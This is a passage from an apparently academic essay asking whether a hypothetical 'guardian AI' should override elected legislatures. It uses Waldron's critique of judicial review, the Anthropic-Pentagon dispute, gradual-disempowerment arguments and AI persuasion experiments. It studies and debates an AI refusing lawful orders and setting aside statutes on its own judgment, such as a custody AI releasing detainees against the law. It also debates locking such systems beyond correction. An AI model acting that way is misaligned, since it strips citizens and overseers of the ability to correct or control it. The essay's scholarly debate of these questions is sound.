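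Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a company that grants exceptions case by case has a say in those cases, and the government was entitled to refuse that arrangement.

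Anthropic's defenders start from the ordinary freedom of a business to turn down a sale. The company restricted only what the Department could do with Claude, and the Department had other vendors. Anthropic also had some claim to know where its own model was likely to fail. Whatever Anthropic's contract said, Congress could still forbid the two uses or require AI suppliers to accept every lawful one. The defenders add that the government's reply went far beyond buying elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

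On the narrow question, Anthropic's side has the better argument. The demand for "any lawful use" came from a memorandum by a cabinet secretary, whom the president appoints, and Congress had not voted for it. No statute was defeated, which matters under Waldron's distinction between the executive and the legislature. Bickel's complaint did cover the acts of an elected executive, but a court that rules against a president stops him from acting, and Anthropic did not stop the government. Its refusal left the Department free to get the same work done by someone else, so it was not a veto, as Hegseth called it. It would have been closer to one if he had used the Defense Production Act and the company had still refused, because it would then have defied an order made under a statute.

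The government's argument is stronger as a warning about what happens when it has no other supplier. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles under which its contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that such limits are intolerable in themselves, though the two companies' terms may differ on who decides whether a use breaks them. It also means the Department may not get what it wanted by changing suppliers. If every leading developer refused the same use, a handful of companies would in practice be setting policy on uses the law did not address. The majority could still get its way, but only by legislating, which is much slower than signing another contract.

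In November 2025, before the dispute became public, Anderson Cooper of CBS News raised a broader version of Hegseth's complaint in a *60 Minutes* interview with Amodei. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Townhall quotes Amodei as answering, "No one, no one, honestly no one," after saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies were making such decisions. The Townhall column replies that nobody should have elected them, because companies answer to the market and to a government that regulates them. This fairly explains why a business needs no votes to decline a sale. It is less convincing about surveillance, because the people being watched are not the customers and have no say through the market in whether Anthropic sells.

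### What a guardian AI would face

The D.C. Circuit's ruling means a government can remove a guardian AI before it ever refuses an important order. If the ruling stands, a US defense secretary could probably exclude a model because its makers had trained it to refuse orders it judged illegitimate, even if the makers were not hostile. The secretary's case would be easier if the makers had said openly what the model would refuse.

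A government's power to replace an AI is reassuring in the detention case. A ministry that disliked the releases could replace the custody AI, as the Department replaced Claude, and the 290 legislators would get the law they voted for after some delay. That power is much less reassuring in the election case, because a government planning to postpone elections could first use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove any system likely to object. Scott Alexander's AI soldiers could be replaced in the same way, since whoever buys them can choose different ones.

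The comparison fails in one important way. Anthropic could not see or stop what the Department did with Claude, whereas the custody AI logs every arrest and controls the cells. A country with only one such system also might not be able to replace it within months. The dispute also did not test whether Claude itself would refuse to carry out a law, because Congress had not passed one.

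## Does the case against judicial review also count against an AI?

The custody AI in the detention case defeats a statute, which Anthropic did not do in its dispute with the Pentagon. In 2006, Waldron made the fullest argument against letting an unelected body do that, though he was writing about judges. He tried to state it without relying on any court's good or bad rulings, because people tend to judge judicial review by whether they like the results. His argument is therefore a useful test for a guardian AI, which has no record of rulings.

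### The four assumptions

Waldron limits his argument to societies that meet four conditions, which he calls the core case. Their democratic institutions work reasonably well, with universal adult suffrage, fair and regular elections, and a legislature that debates bills seriously. They have independent courts, mostly unelected, that hear lawsuits and uphold the rule of law. Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights. And these people disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require.

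He accepts that the legislature will pass some unjust laws and that citizens will disagree about which ones they are. He also accepts that his argument may fail if any of its conditions is not met, though he doesn't think such a failure would automatically justify judicial review.

The country in the detention case meets all four conditions. It is doubtful that the country in the election case does, because a legislature that postpones its own election no longer faces regular elections. The detention case is therefore the fairer test.

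Because people disagree about rights, they need some procedure for settling what the police may do in the meantime. Waldron considers the rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights. This rule can't settle anything, because people disagree about whether the law violates rights. An engineer might easily give the custody AI the same instruction, to apply every statute unless it violates rights. This modest-sounding instruction would leave the AI to decide the whole dispute.

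Waldron divides the reasons for choosing a procedure into outcome-related reasons, which concern how likely the procedure is to reach the right decision, and process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the result. For example, if a child misbehaves on a bus, another passenger may be a better judge of whether she deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to her parent. Waldron argues that the outcome-related reasons do not clearly favour courts and the process-related reasons strongly favour legislatures, so he does not have to say how much weight each kind should get.

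### Do courts reason better about rights?

Waldron disputes three arguments for judicial review: that judges see how a law affects real people, that a bill of rights keeps their attention on the right question, and that they give reasons. He argues that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, it is mostly no longer about the individual, and advocacy groups have often picked the litigant to suit a general argument. Legislators also hear about individuals. New Jersey passed Megan's Law, which created a register of sex offenders, after the murder of one girl.

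He thinks the text of a bill of rights does as much harm as good. People who disagree about rights can agree on a bill only if its wording leaves their disagreements unresolved, so the wording is little help when those disagreements come back. Judges then argue about how to interpret the words. Omissions can also mislead them. If the bill protects property but not welfare, judges may give property too much weight and strike down laws meant to help the poor.

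Waldron cites *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, when discussing the reasons judges give. Only a few paragraphs of the Supreme Court's opinion, which ran to about fifty pages, addressed the moral importance of reproductive rights and the status of the fetus. He blames judges' worry about their own legitimacy, which leads them to spend their effort showing that a text or precedent authorises them to decide.

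He contrasts this with the House of Commons on 22 July 1966, when members debated the principles of a bill to liberalise abortion law. The debate runs to 38,603 words in the official record, Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 22 July 1966 Series 5 Vol. 732* (1966). The government stayed neutral, the parties allowed a free vote, and the bill passed this stage by 223 to 29, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Reforming Abortion Laws*. Waldron admires how directly members discussed the fetus, the predicament of pregnant women and the law's role in private morality. Norman St John-Stevas, a Catholic member who voted against the bill, praised the debate and the moderation of the bill's sponsor. Waldron doubts that any opponent of abortion ever felt so well heard by the Supreme Court.

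One good debate shows that a legislature can debate well, not that it usually does. Parties seldom let their members vote freely, and the 252 who voted were well under half the House. Waldron answers that legislatures depart from their purpose when they make panicky or sectarian laws, whereas courts get distracted by text and precedent even when they are working properly. That describes the two institutions fairly, but detention without charge is just the kind of subject on which legislatures panic. Courts have panicked too. In 1944 the US Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from internment. The two institutions' records are roughly even, which is enough for Waldron's argument.

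This half of his argument is weaker against an AI, because an AI need not reason like a lawyer. Its designers could have it set precedent aside and consider how a month in a cell affects a suspect and what the police could learn in that time. The custody AI would also see every arrest, while a supreme court sees only a few selected cases. Some of the problem would return if the designers told the AI to interpret the bill of rights as a court does. The AI would still know far more about the people in the cells than about the people a released suspect might harm, whereas a legislature can hear from both.

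Reasoning directly about morality invites an objection, though. Waldron quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a 1992 dissent that the public mostly left judges alone as long as they seemed to be doing lawyers' work on texts and traditions. Once judges make value judgements, Scalia argued, citizens will notice that their own are "quite as good as those taught in any law school". An AI that never claimed to be doing lawyers' work would face that objection from its first release.

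In *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (2008), the Canadian legal scholar Allan Hutchinson argues that there is no truth about rights apart from what citizens work out in democratic debate. No expert can therefore have special access to it, and we can compare institutions only by their processes. He would still allow a second body to check legislation, provided it was more representative than a court and included non-lawyers. If he is right, better moral reasoning would not count in an AI's favor, because the question of whether it judges rights better than a parliament has no answer. But this makes it hard to say what the 210 legislators mean when they insist, after losing, that the majority got it wrong. Waldron's position is easier to accept because he allows that there may be a truth about rights, and says only that citizens cannot agree on what it is.

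### The dissenting citizen

Waldron presents the process-related half as a conversation with a citizen who must live with a decision that she reasonably thinks is wrong. She asks why these people, and not others such as herself, got to decide. She also asks why, even if they were the right people, the ones among them who agreed with her did not count for more.

Suppose she opposed the detention law. A defender of the legislature can tell her that the 500 members got to decide because she and every other adult had an equal vote in choosing them. Each member who shared her view had the same vote as every other member, but there were fewer of them. Majority voting does not favour either result in advance, and it gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less.

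Waldron relies here on a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. It shows that, for choices between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule doesn't treat the options alike. It would require 334 votes for the detention law, so 167 opponents could defeat 333 supporters, and each opponent's vote would count about twice as much as each supporter's. The dissenting citizen would prefer that rule today, but she couldn't justify it to the supporters.

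Legislators get equal weight because they represent voters, not by personal right. Waldron thinks that majority voting at elections and then in the chamber reasonably approximates a vote by everyone, but the approximation can be quite rough. The philosopher Annabelle Lever's *Democracy and Judicial Review* (2009) cites a study of 45 elections in which only two, Australia's in 1975 and France's in 1981, gave a party or pre-election alliance a clear majority of the votes. The 290 may therefore represent fewer than half the voters. Waldron asks only that the system be reasonably fair and able to reform itself, as New Zealand's did when it adopted proportional representation in 1993. That seems enough here, since an unelected body does not represent voters any better when a legislature represents them poorly.

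Some decisions should not be made by majority vote. Dworkin persuaded Waldron that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, although they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. By the same reasoning, a legislature may vote on how long the police can hold suspects, but majority rule would not justify a vote to imprison one named person. The objection to judicial review would therefore be much weaker against an AI that refused to carry out such a vote than against one that set aside the general law.

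If the nine justices of the US Supreme Court make the decision, a citizen who disagrees can ask why they should decide and why a majority of them should prevail. The justices' defenders can answer the first question by saying that an elected president chose them and elected senators approved them. Waldron grants that this is something, but calls it "staggeringly inadequate" beside the regular election of legislators. The second question is harder to answer. Like legislators, the justices decide by majority, but they represent nobody, so none of them can demand equal weight on anyone's behalf.

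In *Five to Four* (2014), Waldron lists three usual defences of majority voting (that it is efficient, finds the best answer and respects political equality) and doubts that they work for courts. Courts also need not decide by bare majority, since a couple of American states require more than a simple majority of their supreme court to strike down a statute (Double Aspect, *In Defence of Judicial Majorities*, 2015).

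### The same questions about an AI

After the custody AI releases a suspect, a voter who supports the detention law can ask the ministry both questions. The question about weight is harder to answer for an AI than for a court. When a court rules five to four, she can see that four judges agreed with her and can usually read their reasons, but the AI issues a single answer. If its designers had told it to weigh every citizen's opinion equally, it would be trying to do what elections already do, and it could not set aside a view just because it found that view mistaken. If it gives some opinions more weight than others, she is entitled to know whose and why.

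If the ministry argued that elected officials chose the AI, its defence would be weaker than the same defence of judges. Voters often know what kind of judge a president will appoint, and senators question the nominee in public. A ministry buys software under a contract, and few voters could name the model. The supplier might later update it and change how it interprets the right to liberty, which would be rather like replacing a judge without a nomination. The defence is stronger if the minister can dismiss the AI at any time, but then the 290 can have their law enforced, and the AI no longer has a final say to defend. Waldron noticed a similar tension in the case for judges. The more their defenders stress that politicians chose them, the less they can claim that courts offer something politics doesn't.

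A second answer is that the AI has no interests of its own. This might matter because, according to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Waldron quotes, people judge badly when the result affects them. The AI cannot be imprisoned or killed in a train bombing. But Raz also says that unaffected people may not try honestly to find out what is just, or may fail to understand the plight of those affected. Elected legislatures bring affected people into the decision partly for that reason.

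The answer also assumes that the majority was voting for its own interests. Waldron separates the people who vote for a law from the people who benefit from it, and thinks talk of majority tyranny is justified mainly when the two groups coincide. In the detention case they don't, because people on both sides could be arrested by mistake or killed in an attack. Even perfect impartiality would not give the AI the right to decide, just as having no stake in the child's punishment does not give the other passenger on the bus the right to decide it.

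The ministry might instead defend the AI by saying that it only applies a rule. This defense fails for the same reason it fails for judges, whose defenders sometimes say that they merely enforce what the people wrote into the bill of rights. Waldron replies that the bill is relevant to the dispute but does not settle it, so the AI's rule must be a reading of liberty that someone has built into the system. Applying that reading identically to every suspect is a real advantage over tired or prejudiced officials, but it does not explain why the voter should accept the reading.

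Someone could defend the rule as a promise the country made to itself, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. Waldron thinks the comparison works only when the constraint guards against a moment of madness. Citizens who have debated detention and changed their minds are not in that position. A law the legislature rushed through on the night of a bombing would fit the comparison better, but the AI would then have to judge whether the legislators were panicking or had changed their minds.

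### Why a thousand copies do not make a majority

The ministry could respond in a way no court could, by running a thousand copies of the model on the detention law and reporting that 990 found a violation. That result would not outweigh the legislature's vote of 290 to 210, despite the wider margin, because legislators' votes count because they represent citizens, and the copies represent no one. The ministry could get 9,900 votes by running ten thousand copies, without hearing from one more person. Treating voters equally is fair when each has a claim to be heard, and copying a program creates no new claim. AI delegates that took instructions from a thousand separate citizens would be different, because they would vote on behalf of people who have such claims.

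The agreement might still be evidence that the answer is correct. The usual argument for this comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than its members if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters make their mistakes independently. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 73% of the time. A legislature of 500 with the same individual ability would almost never be wrong, and Waldron points out that the theorem favours the larger body. But real legislators vote with their parties, so their mistakes aren't independent, and the theorem overstates the reliability of parliaments too.

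Copies of one model badly fail the independence condition because they have had the same training, so if one has a mistaken idea of liberty, the others will too. If a thousand copies are each right 60% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right 60% of the time. Running the model repeatedly averages out random variation in its answers, as asking one judge the same question on several days might, but the result is still one judge's opinion. Agreement among models from different companies would be better evidence, although they learn from much of the same text. Even complete agreement would bear only on whether the releases were right, not on the voter's question of why the machines' opinion should prevail over hers.

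### Checking bills before they become law

Having the AI review bills before they became law would not avoid the problem. Waldron suspected that much the same objection applies to courts that do this, and it applies to the AI because the voter could still ask both her questions if it blocked the detention bill the day before it took effect.

An AI that only warned legislators would be much easier to defend. Waldron respects the argument that legislators can't always foresee which rights a bill will affect, and thinks it supports alerting them to the problem and leaving the decision to them. New Zealand's attorney general must already tell parliament when a bill appears inconsistent with the country's bill of rights. An AI could check every clause and late amendment in the same way.

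### Holding the government to account

Lever agrees with Waldron that nobody can show that judges protect rights better than legislators do, but she defends strong review on process-related grounds. She denies that voting is the only democratic way to give people power. The ancient Athenians thought lotteries were more democratic than elections, because elections let the same people hold office repeatedly. She also argues that judges can be accountable without facing voters, because they publish reasons that litigants can use against them in later cases.

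Lever's main argument is that strong review expresses citizens' authority over the people who govern them, whether or not the court decides better than the legislature would. It lets someone who thinks her government has violated her rights take it to court, as she could a neighbour or a company.

Lever gives the example of British mothers, who for much of the twentieth century could not legally consent to surgery for their children if they were married or divorced. Parliament had a depression, a world war and reconstruction to deal with. The government changed the law in 1973, after the MP Joan Vickers used a bill of her own to publicise the problem. Lever doubts that any democratic principle required women to wait for that change. She also thinks weak review would not be enough, because ministers who know from a court's declaration that they are violating rights can still do nothing.

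Waldron suggested that people go to court to give their opinions more weight than elections would. Lever calls this ungenerous, and in the case of the guardianship law she is right. Parliament had long neglected that old rule, so a court that struck it down would have overridden very little recent judgement. The detention law is different because the legislature has just debated it and voted. A suspect who sues over it is entitled to make the government explain itself. It is less clear that the court's view should then prevail, and Lever's argument does not remove the complaint of voters whose side won in the legislature.

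The custody AI does not give the detained man what Lever values, a way to hold officials to account. The courts Waldron describes wait until someone brings a claim and then hear both sides. The AI opens the cell without being asked, and no minister has to justify the law to him. His freedom may matter much more to him than an explanation.

Designers could bring the AI closer to Lever's model by letting the suspect bring the challenge, making the ministry answer it, and having the AI publish reasons that it must follow in later cases. Citizens would also need to be able to bring cases against each other before it, because Lever thinks government should answer in the same forum as everyone else. Her view of competence would still cause difficulty, because she argues that judges, like voters, need only ordinary abilities above some minimum, since democracy trusts ordinary people with power.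 But people who want an AI to protect rights usually say that it would be exceptionally good at it, which is the kind of claim she set out to avoid.

An AI might serve her purpose better as the suspect's lawyer. It could prepare every detainee's case at little cost, including those of people who could never afford to sue the government, and judges would hear the argument. Waldron would still object if those judges could strike down the law, but the country would not have given a second unelected body the power to overrule its legislature.

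## What if AI itself has weakened the democracy being overruled?

Waldron's objection to overruling the 290 legislators applies only while their country meets the four conditions of his core case, and AI could make one of them fail. The guardian meant to restrain the legislature would then be built on the same technology that had damaged it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could weaken democracy without rebelling or making a sudden leap in ability. They think votes are only part of what makes governments serve their citizens. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and staff offices and the army, which gives them a reason to keep those people reasonably content. If AI takes over these jobs, that reason weakens even though elections carry on as before. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure the effects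 it predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### A legislature that no longer needs its citizens

The first condition, a working elected legislature, is the most vulnerable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government that could fund itself from taxes on AI companies would need those workers and soldiers less. The closest existing example is the "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue, taxes its citizens little, and uses the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

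The oil comparison supports them only partly. Norway earns a great deal from oil, yet *Democracy Report 2026* from the V-Dem Institute (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the top three countries for liberal democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work and pay tax. Its experience suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall, though no country has yet tried to maintain them without needing its workers.

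Workers have received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and most people's spending power comes from their wages. If AI pushed that share towards zero and governments did not redistribute the gains, the owners of AI would hold most of the money available for lobbying and campaigns. Everyone would still have one vote, but Waldron's argument also requires a legislature that can correct serious inequalities of representation. Companies that benefited from the inequality could pay to prevent the correction, much as the tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence laws and attitudes.

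Reliance on AI advice could damage even an honest legislature. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Waldron counts on committees, a second chamber and several rounds of debate, which catch mistakes largely because different people examine the bill. If the minister, the opposition and the committee clerks all consult the same model, one error in it could pass every stage. The 290 and the 210 would still disagree, but about a question the model had framed. It is unclear how far officials already rely on AI in this way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking this, along with the complexity of legislation, but give no figures.

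### Courts, rights and good faith

AI could weaken the courts, the second condition, in two ways. If it drafts and interprets much of the law, the law may become too complex for people to follow, and judges may need AI to explain it. A government whose police and soldiers are mostly machines could also ignore rulings with less risk, because it would need few people who might refuse its orders. Weak courts make poor reviewers, so their weakness does not strengthen the case for judicial review. A supporter of the custody AI might say that a country with weak courts is the one that needs a substitute for them, but a government able to ignore its judges could probably ignore or replace the AI too.

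The third condition is that most people care about rights, including other people's. A government that no longer depends on its citizens has less to lose by taking away their liberties. AI could also change what citizens believe if it wrote and selected most of what they read. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that one spread by machines would not.

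Self-interested persuasion by AI can leave the fourth condition, disagreement in good faith, intact. Suppose a company that sells custody systems pays for AI to argue for 30 days' detention in millions of private conversations. The company acts out of self-interest, but the voters it wins over may be sincere and may care about liberty as much as before. Waldron asks whether people take one another's rights seriously, and voters can do that whoever persuaded them. A better objection is that if only one side can afford the most effective persuader, citizens no longer take part as equals, which would violate the first condition.

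### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large that advantage might be. They ran four online experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

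| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's further lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had picked the topics, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Some later had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

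The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It sent almost 300 words at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accuracy mattered little, because inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

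Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

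These results show that AI could make elections less equal, but not that it has. Points on the scale measure agreement, which does not translate directly into votes. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few campaigns can get 14 minutes of a voter's attention. But a campaign could hold its conversations in the last weeks before a vote, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a lasting effect.

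Much also depends on who controls the systems. Hackenburg and colleagues think the biggest gains might go to the richest users, or to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a supplier's models argued for the detention law but not against it, the debate would be lopsided even if every citizen had the same access. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

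### Democracy is declining, but AI may not be the cause

Many countries are moving away from Waldron's core case. Nord and colleagues, whose data draw on the judgements of more than 4,200 experts, count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They class 44 countries, with 41% of the world's people, as becoming more autocratic, up from 12 countries in 2005. About 74% of people live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies, which have both fair elections and effective checks on the government. The United States dropped out of that group in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem's measure of how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in one year, though American elections had so far held up.

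None of this shows that AI is responsible. When the researchers weight countries by population, the decline starts after 2003, long before persuasive chatbots existed. The governments concerned mostly use old methods. Of the 44, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society. AI may speed up the decline in future, but for now the case for that rests on arguments like those of Kulveit and colleagues.

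The V-Dem figures also show how hard it is to tell when a democracy has failed. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. An AI instructed to overrule the legislature only once democracy had broken down would have to judge whether its own country had crossed that line, while the government and the opposition disputed the answer.

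### Can the legislature be repaired instead?

Waldron thinks that even where one of the conditions has clearly failed, judicial review may not help or may be open to other objections. He would first ask whether the country can mend its legislature.

Some repairs look feasible. One is to hold campaign AI to human speed, which removed its lead over the best human persuaders in the laboratory persuasion experiments but would be hard to enforce in private chats. Because most of the persuasive effect fades within months, even a limit that applied only shortly before a vote might help. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to support people and human work, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because firms and states would have strong reasons to evade costly limits,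 and countries that complied might fall behind those that did not.

Legislators may also refuse to change the rules under which they won. New Zealand's legislators changed theirs, but Waldron accepts that some American legislators have an entrenched interest in the status quo. He also says American courts have scarcely dared to intervene over the drawing of electoral districts, which he calls disgraceful. So an unelected body won't necessarily fix what politicians have failed to fix. Still, he allows that some questions of rights are too urgent to wait for a better legislature, and a suspect on his tenth day in a cell without charge could fairly say that his case raises one.

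### Does the guardian have the same fault?

Waldron sees no point in giving the decision to judges who are as corrupt or prejudiced as the legislators. Whether this objection applies to an AI depends on how the democracy was weakened. If the government has stopped listening to citizens because it depends on taxes from AI companies, the custody AI does not necessarily have the same incentive. But if one company's models shape both what voters hear and what officials advise, a custody AI from that company would extend the company's influence to detention cells.

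A guardian from another supplier would be safer, but somebody would have to check it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that when people do review the decisions of AI systems in government, they may rely on more AI to do it. Officials who need a model's help to judge the legislative advice they receive would be no better able to judge the guardian.

Prejudice is harder to assess. An AI has no seat to lose to angry voters, but it learns from what people write, and if most of a country despises a minority, much of that writing will reflect it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises a similar concern when it calls today's models majoritarian machines. Designers can try to correct for the prejudice if they notice it and do not share it.

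### Would it make repair harder?

Waldron mentions speculation that American state legislatures pass careless laws because they know the courts will catch the worst of them, though he does not know how far this is true. A guardian AI would make carelessness more tempting than a court does because it acts immediately. Legislators could vote for 90 days' detention, take credit for being tough, and rely on the AI to release the detainees. Voters would never see the results that might have turned them against the law.

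Kulveit and colleagues describe a related problem they call shifting the burden. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they are protected from the market but dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. A guardian AI would shift the burden again, because citizens who relied on it for protection from the state would have no protection from the guardian if it went wrong.

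The custody AI could also help repair a damaged democracy. If police used the detention law against people organising for electoral reform, releasing them would let the campaign continue. But the AI's supporters still need to show how the country would get back to deciding such questions for itself. Waldron thinks the drawbacks of judicial review may be worth accepting in a damaged political system "for the time being", and the same limit should apply to an AI.

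### Who sympathises with the minority?

Among non-core cases, Waldron finds judicial review most plausible for protecting "discrete and insular minorities." The phrase comes from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), where Justice Harlan Stone of the US Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against such groups might disable the political processes that normally protect minorities. For Waldron, a group is insular only if its members share so few interests with other people that they can't build coalitions. A group that loses every vote, as Bolsheviks in the United States did, is not insular for that reason alone.

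The detention law does not obviously have such victims, since the police could arrest anyone. But suppose they used it almost entirely against one small religious community, which no party courted and whose few representatives were always outvoted. The people whose rights were at stake would then be the people who kept losing the votes. Waldron would recognise this as a tyranny of the majority, and his core argument would no longer count against overruling the law.

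He would still ask where the community's sympathisers are. Defenders of judicial review usually assume that the public shares the prejudice but part of the elite does not, and that sympathetic judges can act on their views more safely than politicians who face voters. If ordinary people are more sympathetic than the elite, a legislature will probably protect the minority better, because elections bring public sympathy into the legislature and courts have no similar mechanism. If nobody outside the minority sympathises, no institution is likely to help.

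With an AI, the sympathy might also come from its makers. A foreign company could build a model that protected a group most of the country despised, even if no local judge would. But the company's sympathies might cover one minority and not another, and the people it protected would have no say in that. The company would also be less secure than a judge with life tenure, since it needs customers. The US defense secretary blacklisted Anthropic a few days after the company refused his terms.

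A country worried about its minorities might do better to strengthen another level of elected government than to build an AI guardian. Waldron points out that, despite the excitement over *Brown*, Black Americans ultimately needed strong legislation, the Civil Rights Act, which Congress passed while many state governments resisted.

### What courts have done for failing democracies

Evidence from courts gives some support to the case for the guardian. Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that established independent courts prevent shifts towards authoritarian rule. Established courts also helped prevent the collapse of non-democratic regimes. An unelected body can apparently help preserve a political system, which Waldron's argument neither assumes nor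 rules out.

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of courts from whatever allowed those courts to stay independent. Politicians who leave judges alone may be people who would not seize power anyway. The data also end before the recent decline, in which the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. Gibler and Randazzo's result is about established courts, whereas a guardian AI would be new, and nobody knows whether it would gain the same standing.

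Courts are also vulnerable when democracy weakens. *Judicial Backsliding* (2024), a set of slides on how governments undermine judges, summarises a theory that courts are less independent when the executive has more party support in the legislature. It adds that courts whose budgets are at risk adjust their rulings to suit whoever controls the money.

Some scholars explain independent courts as insurance for ruling parties, which have reason to want fair judges in place if they expect to lose power one day. *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence* reports doubts that the theory works well outside democracies and notes that researchers know little about how judicial independence develops. *The Case for Independent Courts* tests the theory on autocracies by estimating each regime's risk of losing office from year to year. If the theory is even roughly right, advanced AI would weaken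 this motive for protecting courts, because a government with machine police and the country's most persuasive campaigners would expect to stay in office.

### Who would build it?

The case for a guardian AI is strongest where the majority ignores a minority, judges give way to ministers and the state depends little on its citizens. But the government of such a country would also choose the AI's supplier, write its specification and appoint its inspectors. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI appeals to states that value control because a system under effective control, unlike human officials, would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Such a government would probably buy a custody AI that would not release prisoners against its wishes.

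A country could instead build its AI guardian early, while its institutions still worked, but Waldron's objection would then apply in full. To avoid this, the designers might give the AI no power until democracy failed, but someone would have to declare that it had. A failing legislature would be unlikely to do so. If the AI decided for itself, one mistake would put it in charge of a healthy democracy. An independent court could decide, if one still existed.

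The guardian would also have to keep working through the decline it was built to respond to. Democracies usually weaken over years, and each new government would inherit the ministry that maintained the system, with the power to update it, cut its funding or replace it. Courts face this danger too, but judges work in public, and their colleagues and lawyers can object when a government interferes. A change to a model's training might go unnoticed until the system failed to release a prisoner it should have freed. The designers could lock future governments out of the system, but then nobody could correct the AI's mistakes.

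## Would being right more often entitle an AI to overrule a legislature?

Waldron's argument relies partly on a premise about competence. Courts and legislatures seem to judge rights about equally well, so the process-related reasons decide the matter. An AI might judge rights better. Whether any existing system does is a separate question, but suppose the custody AI understood liberty better than the 500 legislators. Its defenders could then say that fewer people would suffer injustice if it had the final word.

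### Authority as a service

The best philosophical support for this view comes from Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates this with Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine. Andy already has reason to take the drug that will cure him, and he is more likely to take it if he obeys his doctor than if he chooses for himself. Under what Raz calls the normal justification thesis, this gives the doctor authority over him about drugs, so Andy should let her instruction replace his own reasoning and not treat it as one more opinion to weigh.

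In the detention case, legislators on both sides care about liberty and preventing attacks, so they have reason to choose a limit that respects both. If they would get closer to that limit by following the AI than by voting, the AI seems to have authority over them under Raz's test, even though nobody elected it, just as doctors can have authority over patients without being elected.

Raz adds a second condition, that reaching the right decision must matter more than deciding for oneself. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. But if she thought it important to decide for herself, the board might have no authority over her even if it chose better. Most people would let an expert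 choose their medicine but not their spouse, and it is harder to say which of these a limit on detention resembles. The man in the cell may think that the right answer matters most, while a voter who has campaigned on the issue may think that citizens should decide even if they decide badly. Waldron's objection can therefore be raised within Raz's own theory.

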